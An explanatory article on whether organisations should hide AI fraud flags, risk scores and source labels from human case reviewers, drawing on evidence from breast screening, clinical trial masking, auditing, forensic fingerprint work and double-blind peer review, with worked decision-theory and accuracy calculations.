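# Blinding human reviewers to AI flags and scores

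## What it means to blind a reviewer to AI

Blinding a human reviewer to AI means keeping the case reviewer, the person who decides a case, from learning some or all of what a model has produced about it. The question arises wherever an organisation uses a model to pick out cases and leaves the decision to a person, as hospitals do with scans, benefit agencies with claims, journals with submitted papers, and AI developers with transcripts of what their systems have done. A flag is the model's mark that a case is worth a look. Often the model also gives each case a score, such as a probability of fraud. Blinding is an old research tool. The organisers of a drug trial, for example, keep doctors from knowing which patients received the drug, so that hopes for the drug do not bias the doctors' assessments.

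### From score to appeal

Suppose an agency pays benefit claimants an advance before their first regular payment, and has trained a model on past claims, some of them fraudulent. A claimant who needs money for rent applies, and the model gives the application a score of 0.62, meaning a 62% probability of fraud. The score is above the agency's threshold of 0.5, so the software flags the claim and holds the payment. The legal magazine Counsel describes the same sequence in British welfare administration, where an algorithm scores claimants and flags those above a threshold for staff to review.

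An official now opens the file, compares the identity documents with the bank details, perhaps telephones the claimant, and approves or declines the advance. If the official declines it, the claimant can appeal, and someone else reviews the decision. Claims that score below the threshold usually go straight to payment. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of this kind and, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, does not tell the official that a model referred the claim.

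### What an organisation can hide

The agency could withhold five things from its official. The broadest is the fact that it uses a model at all. An official who does not know this may assume the claims in the queue are a random sample or referrals from colleagues.

A narrower form of blinding hides only that the model flagged a particular claim. Officials may know from their training that a model screens applications but not know why a given file has reached them. Where reviewers see every case, as radiologists in a screening programme do, blinding also means hiding the absence of a flag, because they could infer from an unmarked scan that the model found nothing.

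The agency could also show the flag and hide the score. The official would then know that the claim had crossed the threshold, but could not tell a 0.51 from a 0.98. Or the agency could hide the reasons for the score, such as a newly opened bank account. The Dutch tax authorities did this with childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that a civil servant had to review each person whom the system marked as a fraud risk, but received no information about why the score was high. The official knew the person was under suspicion but had no way to test that suspicion, which is close to the opposite of what blinding is meant to achieve.

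The last item is the source label, the statement that a finding came from an AI or from a person. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. Deleting those four words would have hidden the source label and left the finding in place. (The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, so a source label can also be false.)

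An agency cannot freely choose which of these items to hide, because some reveal others. An official who sees a score knows that a model exists and, if officials know the threshold, whether the model flagged the claim. Hiding the flag therefore requires hiding the score and the reasons too. Under full blinding, the official decides without ever learning the flag, the score or the source. Under delayed reveal, the official records a judgment before seeing the model's output and may then revise it. Both can fail through a leak, which is any cue, such as a claim's position in the queue, that lets the official infer what the agency meant to hide.

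### Case reviewers and system overseers

The system overseer answers for how the model and the whole review process perform. The overseer is responsible for the threshold of 0.5 and has to notice if the model starts flagging the wrong people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy of such roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In this taxonomy, the official with the claim file is in the loop, and the overseer is mostly over the loop.

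An agency can store every score, let the official decide without seeing it, and give the overseer both the scores and the decisions to compare. The comparison may even be more useful because the official didn't see the score. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) discusses a system that shows experts a score for how well an AI's output fits the evidence. Experts who see a low score may overrule the output more often because of it, so the rate of overruling is no longer a clean test of the score. The fraud model has the same problem. If officials decline claims because the scores are high, the records will make high-scoring claims appear to have deserved it, and the model will look accurate whether it is or not. DWP rates its model by its officials' decisions, which would reveal little about the model's accuracy if the officials were following the score.

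In a small organisation, one person may be both reviewer and overseer, in which case blinding the reviewer also blinds the overseer. Larger organisations have a milder version of this problem, because an overseer who reads aggregate figures is late to learn of harm to an individual claimant.

### How a model's output can distort a judgment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. For example, an official might decline a claim because it was flagged, even though its documents are all in order. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that users of automated systems in aviation and monitoring have both acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. Human-factors researchers call these errors of commission and errors of omission (*Trusting the Tool*,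 2026).

A wrong AI suggestion can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers staged the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures may not carry over to a working clinic.

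Training offers only partial protection against bad AI advice. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose chatbot gave deliberately wrong recommendations in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who received sound advice in all six. No group worked unaided, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

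Anchoring is the pull of a first number or opinion on a later judgment. An official who would have put the chance of fraud at 20% sees a score of 80% and settles on 50%. Researchers often measure such a shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

The weight here is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

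Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for both biases among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction in view. The prediction influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts abandoned judgments they had got right alone in favour of wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, but on average they did better with the AI than without it. Giving advice a lot of weight is not proof of error either. Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving halfway toward honest and independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way.

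Under-reliance means rejecting correct machine advice, as when an official who distrusts the software pays out on a forged tenancy agreement that the model had rightly scored at 95%. In the best-known measured case, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they traced this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and overlooking the overlap between the AI's information and their own. (If two readers draw on the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had independent information.) The researchers had told the radiologists that the scores were well calibrated, meaning that events scored at 80% happen about 80% of the time. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), many still overrode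 confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own.

Reducing one of these faults can increase another. Beck and colleagues measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and overcorrection, the share of correct suggestions that a person rejects. Participants with a more negative view of AI undercorrected less and overcorrected more, and they were more accurate overall. Participants as a whole caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules, which suggests that some undercorrection came from the difficulty of the task rather than from automation bias.

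### How often a flag is right

How much an official should defer to the model depends on how good it is, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge that. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The model flags 300 claims, and 70 of those flags are correct.

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,670 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

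The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems, 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the model flags, 70 in 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, 9,670 in 9,900, or 97.7%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, 70 in 300, or 23%.

A model can thus be right about nearly 98% of honest claimants and still be wrong in more than three flags out of four, because honest claimants are so numerous. The measures are connected:

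PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If the base rate rose to 10% and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, PPV would rise to about 77%. A flag from the same model would therefore deserve far more trust in an office with a 10% base rate than in one with the lower rate.

Hiding a flag withholds a lot of information. In the table, an official who learns that the model flagged a claim has reason to raise the chance of fraud from 1% to 23%. But an official who lets the flag decide will turn away 230 honest people. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are also a frequent cause of disuse, the human-factors term for under-reliance. An official who sees only flagged claims can't catch the 30 frauds that the model missed, whether or not the official is blinded.

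### The dispute over hiding

Advocates of hiding AI scores argue that a reviewer who sees the score stops judging independently, so the agency gets one opinion instead of two. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns more generally that a person can keep the final say while the system shifts their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, participants judged pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians became more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view.

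Advocates of showing reviewers the score reply that hiding it discards information the organisation has already paid for. Their best evidence is *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), which reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. This is a stronger test than a laboratory exercise because it tracked real decisions and their consequences. However, the supervisors were using the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny, whereas in the fraud pipeline the model has already selected those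 cases before an official opens the file.

People who see scores do not always follow them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers focused on extreme scores and disregarded middling ones. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

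The other objection to hiding scores is that it leaves nobody checking the model. An official who can see an absurd score can overrule it. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) call such decisions corrective overrides, and investigated whether they occur by studying a child-maltreatment hotline where a software glitch had shown call workers wrong scores. Advocates of hiding scores answer that checking the model is the overseer's job, and that blind verdicts make that job easier. Their answer holds for errors that show up in aggregate, but it is weaker for a single claim that scored 0.98 because of a misread date of birth. Only a person who can see both the file and the score is likely to catch that error in time.

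An agency considering blinding must judge whether it would improve decisions, given the quality of its model and its officials. If so, it must decide which of the five items to hide, whether to use full blinding or delayed reveal, and who sees the score when several people handle a claim, from the first official to the one who hears the appeal. It must also fill the queue in a way that a claim's presence there does not reveal that it was flagged. Throughout, it must meet its legal duties of human oversight and avoid deceiving its staff.

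## What blinded review has achieved in medicine, auditing and peer review

Organisations hid names and opinions from reviewers long before they used AI, and some have measured the results. Breast screening is the closest human parallel to an AI score, because two people read the same scan and the programme can choose whether the second sees the first's decision. In England, each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates.

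### Second readers in breast screening

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The reading software has a blind setting that shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Second readers worked blind at 14 centres and saw the first reader's opinion at 23, while six centres used both practices. The second reader was blind for about a third of the women.

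When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first decision and 69.8% of the time if they could not. These percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for the women's ages and for differences between readers and centres. When the first reader did not recall the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time in both conditions. Seeing a recall therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to recall, while seeing an all-clear did not make them less likely to. Radiologists call this kind of copying "alliterative error", a term that dates from a 1967 monograph on mistakes in their field.

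Copying matters because a woman is usually recalled without arbitration when both readers vote for recall. For every 1,000 first-time attenders whom the first reader recalls, the model implies that blinding the second reader sends about 49 more to arbitration, where some of them can be cleared. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blind and 4.16% when not, a difference of about 2 women in every 1,000. The share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer (PPV) was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of all women with blinding and 0.86% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sensitivity was almost identical in the two conditions when Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a clear screen.

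Something other than blinding may have produced the better PPV. First readers have no earlier opinion to copy, so blinding the second reader should not change first readers' decisions. Yet first readers recalled 5.09% of women where the second reader was blind and 5.35% where the second reader was not. That 0.26-point gap is more than half the 0.45-point gap among second readers, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways. Those that used the blind setting may have had more experienced staff or served a different population. Alternatively, first readers may decide differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision. The six mixed centres showed a similar pattern, which counts somewhat against differences between centres as the full explanation, but nobody assigned the setting at random there either.

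The evidence that second readers copied first readers is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved outcomes. If first readers at the blinded centres had simply been stricter, recalling only the more suspicious scans, second readers should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less. If second readers had been stricter in general, the difference would also have shown up in the scans that the first reader had passed, but the two conditions hardly differed there.

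A screening programme in the south of the Netherlands provides a cleaner comparison because it alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) covers 44,491 blinded and 42,996 non-blinded screens between 2009 and 2011. The programme had no arbitration at the time, and one vote was enough to send a woman for further tests. In the blinded months, it found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 screens and missed 1.5 that appeared later, compared with 6.5 found and 2.1 missed in the non-blinded months. Sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without.

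The gain came with more follow-up tests for healthy women. The programme recalled 3.3% of women in the blinded months and 2.8% in the others. Weber and colleagues found that, among women who turned out not to have cancer, ultrasound-guided needle biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens and X-ray-guided ones from 4.7 to 5.9.

Blinding thus raised recalls in the Netherlands, whereas in England it was associated with fewer recalls. The two programmes handled disagreement differently. Readers disagree more when they cannot see each other's decisions, and in the Dutch data disputed scans made up 57% of recalls under blinded reading, against 29% under non-blinded reading. Each extra dispute adds a recall where one reader's vote is enough, but gives another chance to cancel a recall where disputes go to arbitration. The Dutch researchers later had a third radiologist rule on the disputed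 scans to estimate what arbitration would have done.

| Programme | Recall rate, not blind / blind | PPV, not blind / blind | Sensitivity, not blind / blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, with arbitration | 4.2% / 4.0% | 20.6% / 22.1% | 82.6% / 82.4% |
| Netherlands, one vote enough | 2.8% / 3.3% | 23% / 22% | 76% / 83% |
| Netherlands, with simulated arbitration | 2.3% / 2.2% | 27.5% / 31.2% | 72.7% / 76.0% |

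The simulated arbiter removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real cancers, and sensitivity under blinded reading fell from 83% back to 76%. Blinding second readers produces more disagreements, and a programme's rule for resolving them therefore determines whether it finds more cancers or recalls fewer healthy women. The Dutch region settled on blinded reading in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*.

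At a Scottish breast screening service, second readers start blind but can open the first reader's opinion whenever they like. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, measured agreement between pairs of readers there over 83,265 examinations. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less with those who had fewer. For four of the 11 readers, agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on who read first, which should not happen if both read independently.

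de Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's agreement and the number of cancers it detected. That is weak reassurance, since some pairs had read only a few hundred scans together and the data did not include cancers that appeared between screens. Nor did the records show when a second reader had looked at the earlier opinion. The researchers suggest that an optional view of it may help newly qualified readers to learn, which is a benefit that strict blinding gives up.

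### Assessors in clinical trials

In clinical trials with masked assessment, the assessor judges an outcome, such as whether a wound has healed, without knowing which treatment the patient received. A few trials used both masked and unmasked assessors for the same outcome, which allows a direct test of the masking.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. They compared the odds ratio that each kind of assessor produced. An odds ratio divides the odds of failure among treated patients by the odds among untreated ones, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. The comparison between assessors is then a ratio of two such ratios:

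ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unmasked assessors / odds ratio from masked assessors

Suppose a masked assessor counts 30 unhealed wounds among 100 treated patients and 40 among 100 untreated ones. The odds ratio for an unhealed wound is (30/70) / (40/60), or 0.64. An unmasked assessor makes the same judgments, except that they count eight more treated patients as healed. Those eight patients are only 4% of the total, but the change lowers the odds ratio to 0.42, about 0.66 times the masked assessor's figure, and makes the treatment look far better than it is.

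In the real trials, the pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unmasked assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference. Unmasked assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than masked assessors among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. Results varied widely between trials, and in every trial the two assessments differed in some way besides masking, such as a delay between them or the use of photographs for one and live inspection for the other. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), a companion review of 16 trials that used rating scales, put the exaggeration at 68%, with an interval from 14% to 230%.

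Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) did not find the effect in a much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, which compared blinded and unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Hróbjartsson also co-authored this study, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups. A later study, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, likewise found a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors across 858 trials.

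The most likely explanation is that the two designs hold different things fixed. If two assessors judge the same patients, neither the patients nor the treatment can explain a difference between their judgments. But a trial that blinds its assessors may also differ from one that doesn't in size, quality of conduct and whom it enrolled, and any of these differences can hide or imitate a bias. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that trials continue blinding until someone repeats their study. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) pooled both kinds of evidence from 41 studies and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors inflate subjective outcomes, by a ratio of 0.69. The effect for other outcomes remained uncertain.

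The paired trials also show that monitoring how often reviewers agree can miss bias. Masked and unmasked assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients, and some disagreement is expected when people judge wounds or angina. The results were distorted because the disagreements mostly went in the same direction.

### Auditors and forensic examiners

Auditors check figures that the client has already written down, and those figures can anchor their judgement. In 1981 Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle asked one group of practising auditors whether serious management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the large firms, and asked another group whether it occurred in more than 200. The auditors then gave their own estimates, which averaged about 17 per 1,000 in the first group and 43 in the second. William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker reported a similar effect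 in 1982. Auditors who saw a client's unaudited figures set the range of values they would accept without further investigation closer to those figures.

A superior's opinion can also influence how a reviewer reads evidence. In an experiment Jeffrey Wilks published in 2002, auditors assessed whether a company was likely to stay in business. Those who learned the partner's view before weighing the evidence read it as more favourable to that view than those who learned it afterwards. Both groups received the same information, only in a different order.

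All three studies were exercises on paper. They show that auditors can be influenced, but not that audit firms catch more misstatements when they hide opinions from their staff. A firm also couldn't hide the client's figures for long, because auditors have to compare them with the evidence. However, auditors can estimate what a figure should be before they look at what the client recorded, and auditing standards already call for this when auditors use trends and ratios as evidence.

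Forensic science has gone further in setting procedures for the order in which examiners receive information. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other examiners confirmed the match knowing that a colleague had already made it. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five fingerprint experts. They showed each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match years before, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Three experts now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer. The sample was very small, and the suggestion was much stronger than in most casework. But each expert was compared with his or her own earlier verdict on the same prints, so differences in skill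 between experts cannot explain the reversals.

One remedy is blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing what the first concluded. It works only if the request doesn't reveal that conclusion. If a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, the second examiner can infer that the first found a match.

The other remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues set out in 2015. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features and how clear they are before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise this record later, but only within limits and with a note of what changed. The rule is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner finds a feature in a smudged print because the suspect's clean print has it. A case manager withholds facts that have no bearing on the comparison, such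 as a confession. The argument for the procedure rests mainly on experiments that demonstrate the bias. Counts of errors before and after a laboratory adopted it would be more persuasive, but they are hard to obtain because the true source of a print in real casework is seldom known for certain.

### Hiding authors' names from peer reviewers

Journals and conferences have run the most randomised trials of blinding, though the information they hide is the author's identity. Reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

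Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the reviewers at a computer science conference on web search into two pools. Only one pool saw the authors' names and institutions. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviewers from each pool. The researchers used the blind reviews to estimate each paper's quality, then estimated how names and institutions affected the reviewers who could see them. For those reviewers, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top university and 2.10 times as high for one from a top technology company. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a paper's chance of a positive review from 25% to about 41%.

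Average scores did not differ significantly between the two pools. Seeing names helped some papers and hurt others, which an overseer who looked only at averages would have missed. One limit of the result is that reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Those who saw names bid for fewer papers and favoured well-known institutions, so the two pools were not fully comparable. Another is that the experiment ended before the discussions that led to acceptance or rejection. Everyone could see the names during those discussions, and the reviewers who had scored blind changed 41 scores while the others changed 32, a difference that chance could easily explain. Learning an author's name after committing to a score seems to have had little effect on the score.

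The largest effect comes from an experiment with a single paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the young researcher Sabiou Inoua, and varied which name appeared on it. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The researchers invited 3,299 people and received 534 reports, according to their conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*. People were also more likely to agree to review the paper if the invitation named Smith, so the researchers compared verdicts among reviewers whose invitations had named nobody. The design is careful, but it covers only one manuscript and an extremely wide gap in fame.

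Trials with ordinary submissions have found smaller and less consistent effects. The journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned 3,739 papers to single-blind or double-blind review between 2019 and 2022. The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* reports that showing reviewers the authors' names favoured authors from richer countries and those with better English, but that hiding the names did not change the gap between men and women. *Editors Are Biased Too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the trial and argues for hiding names from editors as well.

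*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) put 530 conference submissions through both kinds of review. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both, partly because reviewers are inconsistent under either system. Ratings from the two systems predicted later publication about equally well. The researchers concluded that double-blind review does not cure inequity, but that showing names adds too little reliability or validity to justify the risk. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) surveyed 52 experiments on peer review and found that interventions often change how people behave without much changing their core judgments, which depend mostly on who the reviewer is and what they know.

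Hiding names can also make reviewers less consistent with one another. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that ratings of the same paper varied significantly more when reviewers could not see who had written it, and treats this as a loss of reliability. That may be right, but two reviewers who both admire a famous author will agree for a reason unrelated to the paper, and hiding the name removes that agreement. Similarly, in the English screening data, second readers who could see a recall agreed with it more often, but the programme did not find more cancers. A fall in agreement after blinding therefore does not by itself show that reviewers have got worse.

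### What carries over to AI

An author's name describes the person under judgment, so hiding it is like removing a claimant's name and nationality from a benefits file. An agency may have good reason to do that, but hiding a fraud score is a different measure, and the peer-review trials offer little guidance on it. Unlike a fraud score, which is evidence, an author's fame is not supposed to count in a review, so a journal gives up little by hiding it. The same is true of the treatment a trial patient received, even though knowing the treatment influences an assessor through expectation, much as a flag might.

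Hiding why a case was selected comes closer to hiding an AI flag. Screening readers see scans from every woman who attends, so they cannot infer anything from a scan being in the pile. A fingerprint examiner asked to verify a match, or an official whose queue contains only flagged claims, can guess what someone else already suspects. There is little evidence on how hiding the reason for selection affects human reviewers. Dror's study of five experts shows how much a story about a case can sway a specialist, but the screening and peer-review trials did not vary what reviewers knew about how a case had reached them.

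Hiding an earlier reader's opinion is the closest match to hiding a score, so the screening data are the most useful here. They still need adjusting because models and people make different mistakes. A human first reader has off days and blind spots that differ from the next reader's, whereas a model can make the same mistake on every file of a certain kind, and an official who copies it will repeat the mistake just as regularly. A model's score may also influence reviewers more or less than a colleague's opinion does, but the five-point shift among English second readers is not enough to establish this. Those readers were following colleagues who were often right, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment lost accuracy to staged errors.

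The screening programmes also show how an organisation can hide valuable information from a reviewer and still use it. In the English data, about 15% of the women whom a first reader recalled turned out to have cancer, against roughly 1% of all women screened, a large increase much like the one a flag brings in the fraud example. Withholding the first reader's opinion from the second did not measurably reduce the number of cancers found, because the programme compared the two opinions afterwards and sent disagreements to someone else. A benefits agency loses the information if it hides the score from a single official and never compares it with the official's decision. If that official approves a claim that the model scored at 0.98, the payment goes out and nobody examines why the decision and the score differed.

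## Deciding whether hiding the AI's output can improve decisions

An agency that hides a fraud score from an official takes away information the official could have used. A theorem in decision theory implies that this cannot improve a rational person's decisions. David Blackwell developed the underlying theory in the early 1950s, and I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. A designer who wants to hide a score therefore needs a specific reason to think the theorem does not apply.

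### Why free information cannot hurt a rational reviewer

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent and 300 are flagged. Suppose a thorough check costs the agency £50 and always exposes fraud, and each missed fraud costs £1,000. Without the model, an official can check every claim for £500,000, or check none and lose £100,000 to fraud. An official who sees the flags can check only the flagged claims for £15,000 and lose £30,000 to the 30 frauds the model missed. The total is £45,000, which is £55,000 less than checking none, the cheaper option without the model.

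If the flags were worthless, the official could ignore them and the cost would go back to £100,000. The proof is a general version of this point. Every choice open to a person without the information is still open to a person who has it, so the best they can do with it is at least as good:

average over x of (best expected result given x) ≥ best expected result without x

Here x is the information, such as a flag or score. The two sides are equal if no value of x would change what the person does. The inequality holds on average, so a flag can still lead a rational official to the wrong decision on a particular claim.

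The argument assumes that the official knows how reliable the score is, combines it correctly with the evidence in the file, shares the agency's goals, and works just as hard after seeing the score. It also assumes that only the quality of the official's own decision matters. Hiding the score can help if any of these assumptions fails.

### Where the argument breaks down

Not every mistake in weighing a score is a reason to hide it. Suppose an official who puts the chance of fraud at 20% should move to 60% after seeing the score, but moves only to 30%. This under-reliance wastes information, but the official has still moved in the right direction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, prove that, in a standard model of how people revise their beliefs, someone who makes only this mistake never does worse for seeing an AI's prediction.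 If the prediction changes their decision, they switch to the one a rational person would have made. People can do worse if they give the prediction too much weight or overlook that the AI is relying on the same evidence they are.

An official may also do less work after seeing a score. If the score is low, they might skip the phone call that would have exposed a forged tenancy agreement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. Participants also engaged less, and accepted more wrong suggestions, when Beck and colleagues required them to supply a correction for each AI error they reported. An agency with this problem could try making approval and rejection take equal effort before it hides the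 AI's output.

Reviewers who rely on AI may lose skill over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. In examinations done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

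Two further reasons for hiding the score apply even to a perfectly rational official, because the agency wants something other than the best single decision. First, a later step may combine the official's verdict with the model's, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) suggests that this works best when the two make unrelated errors. Second, the overseer may be using officials' verdicts to measure the model, and verdicts that follow the score are useless for that. An agency that hides scores only for measurement can do so on a random sample of claims, which limits the harm to individual decisions.

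### Counting how often people switch

A designer can test whether showing the AI's answer would help. The test needs a set of cases whose correct answers are known. Reviewers judge each case alone, then see the AI's answer and decide again. For yes-or-no decisions, only disagreements matter, because a reviewer who already agrees with the AI has little reason to change. The gain in accuracy from showing the answer is:

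gain = (share of cases where the AI is right and the person wrong × how often the person switches) − (share where the AI is wrong and the person right × how often the person gives way)

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide typical values. They analysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. On average, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of those. The AI was wrong and the person right in 13% of cases, and people gave way in 20% of those. The gain is therefore:

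0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.071 − 0.026 = 0.045

In 1,000 cases, reviewers would correct about 71 of their own errors and introduce 26 new ones, for a gain in accuracy of about 4.5 percentage points.

With these shares of disagreement, hiding the AI's output is better only if people accept its wrong answers at more than 1.6 times (21/13) the rate at which they accept its right ones. That would be a large change from accepting 34% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If only the second rate changed, it would have to rise above 55%. If only the first changed, it would have to fall below 12.4%.

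| Situation | AI right, person wrong | Person switches | AI wrong, person right | Person gives way | Gain from showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Berger and colleagues | 21% | 34% | 13% | 20% | +4.5 points |
| Reviewers resist good advice | 21% | 12.4% | 13% | 20% | 0 |
| Reviewers give way to bad advice | 21% | 34% | 13% | 55% | 0 |
| AI weaker than the reviewers | 13% | 34% | 21% | 20% | +0.2 points |
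| Weaker AI, and reviewers cannot tell good advice from bad | 13% | 34% | 21% | 34% | −2.7 points |

All rows except the first are hypothetical. The last two show why the relative accuracy of the AI and the reviewer matters. The gap between the two shares of disagreement, 21% minus 13%, equals the gap between the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's. A reviewer who is equally likely to follow the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong will therefore gain on average from an AI that is more accurate than they are, and lose from one that is less accurate. If the AI is more accurate, hiding its answer can improve accuracy only if reviewers are especially prone to follow it when it is wrong, or if seeing it makes them work less.

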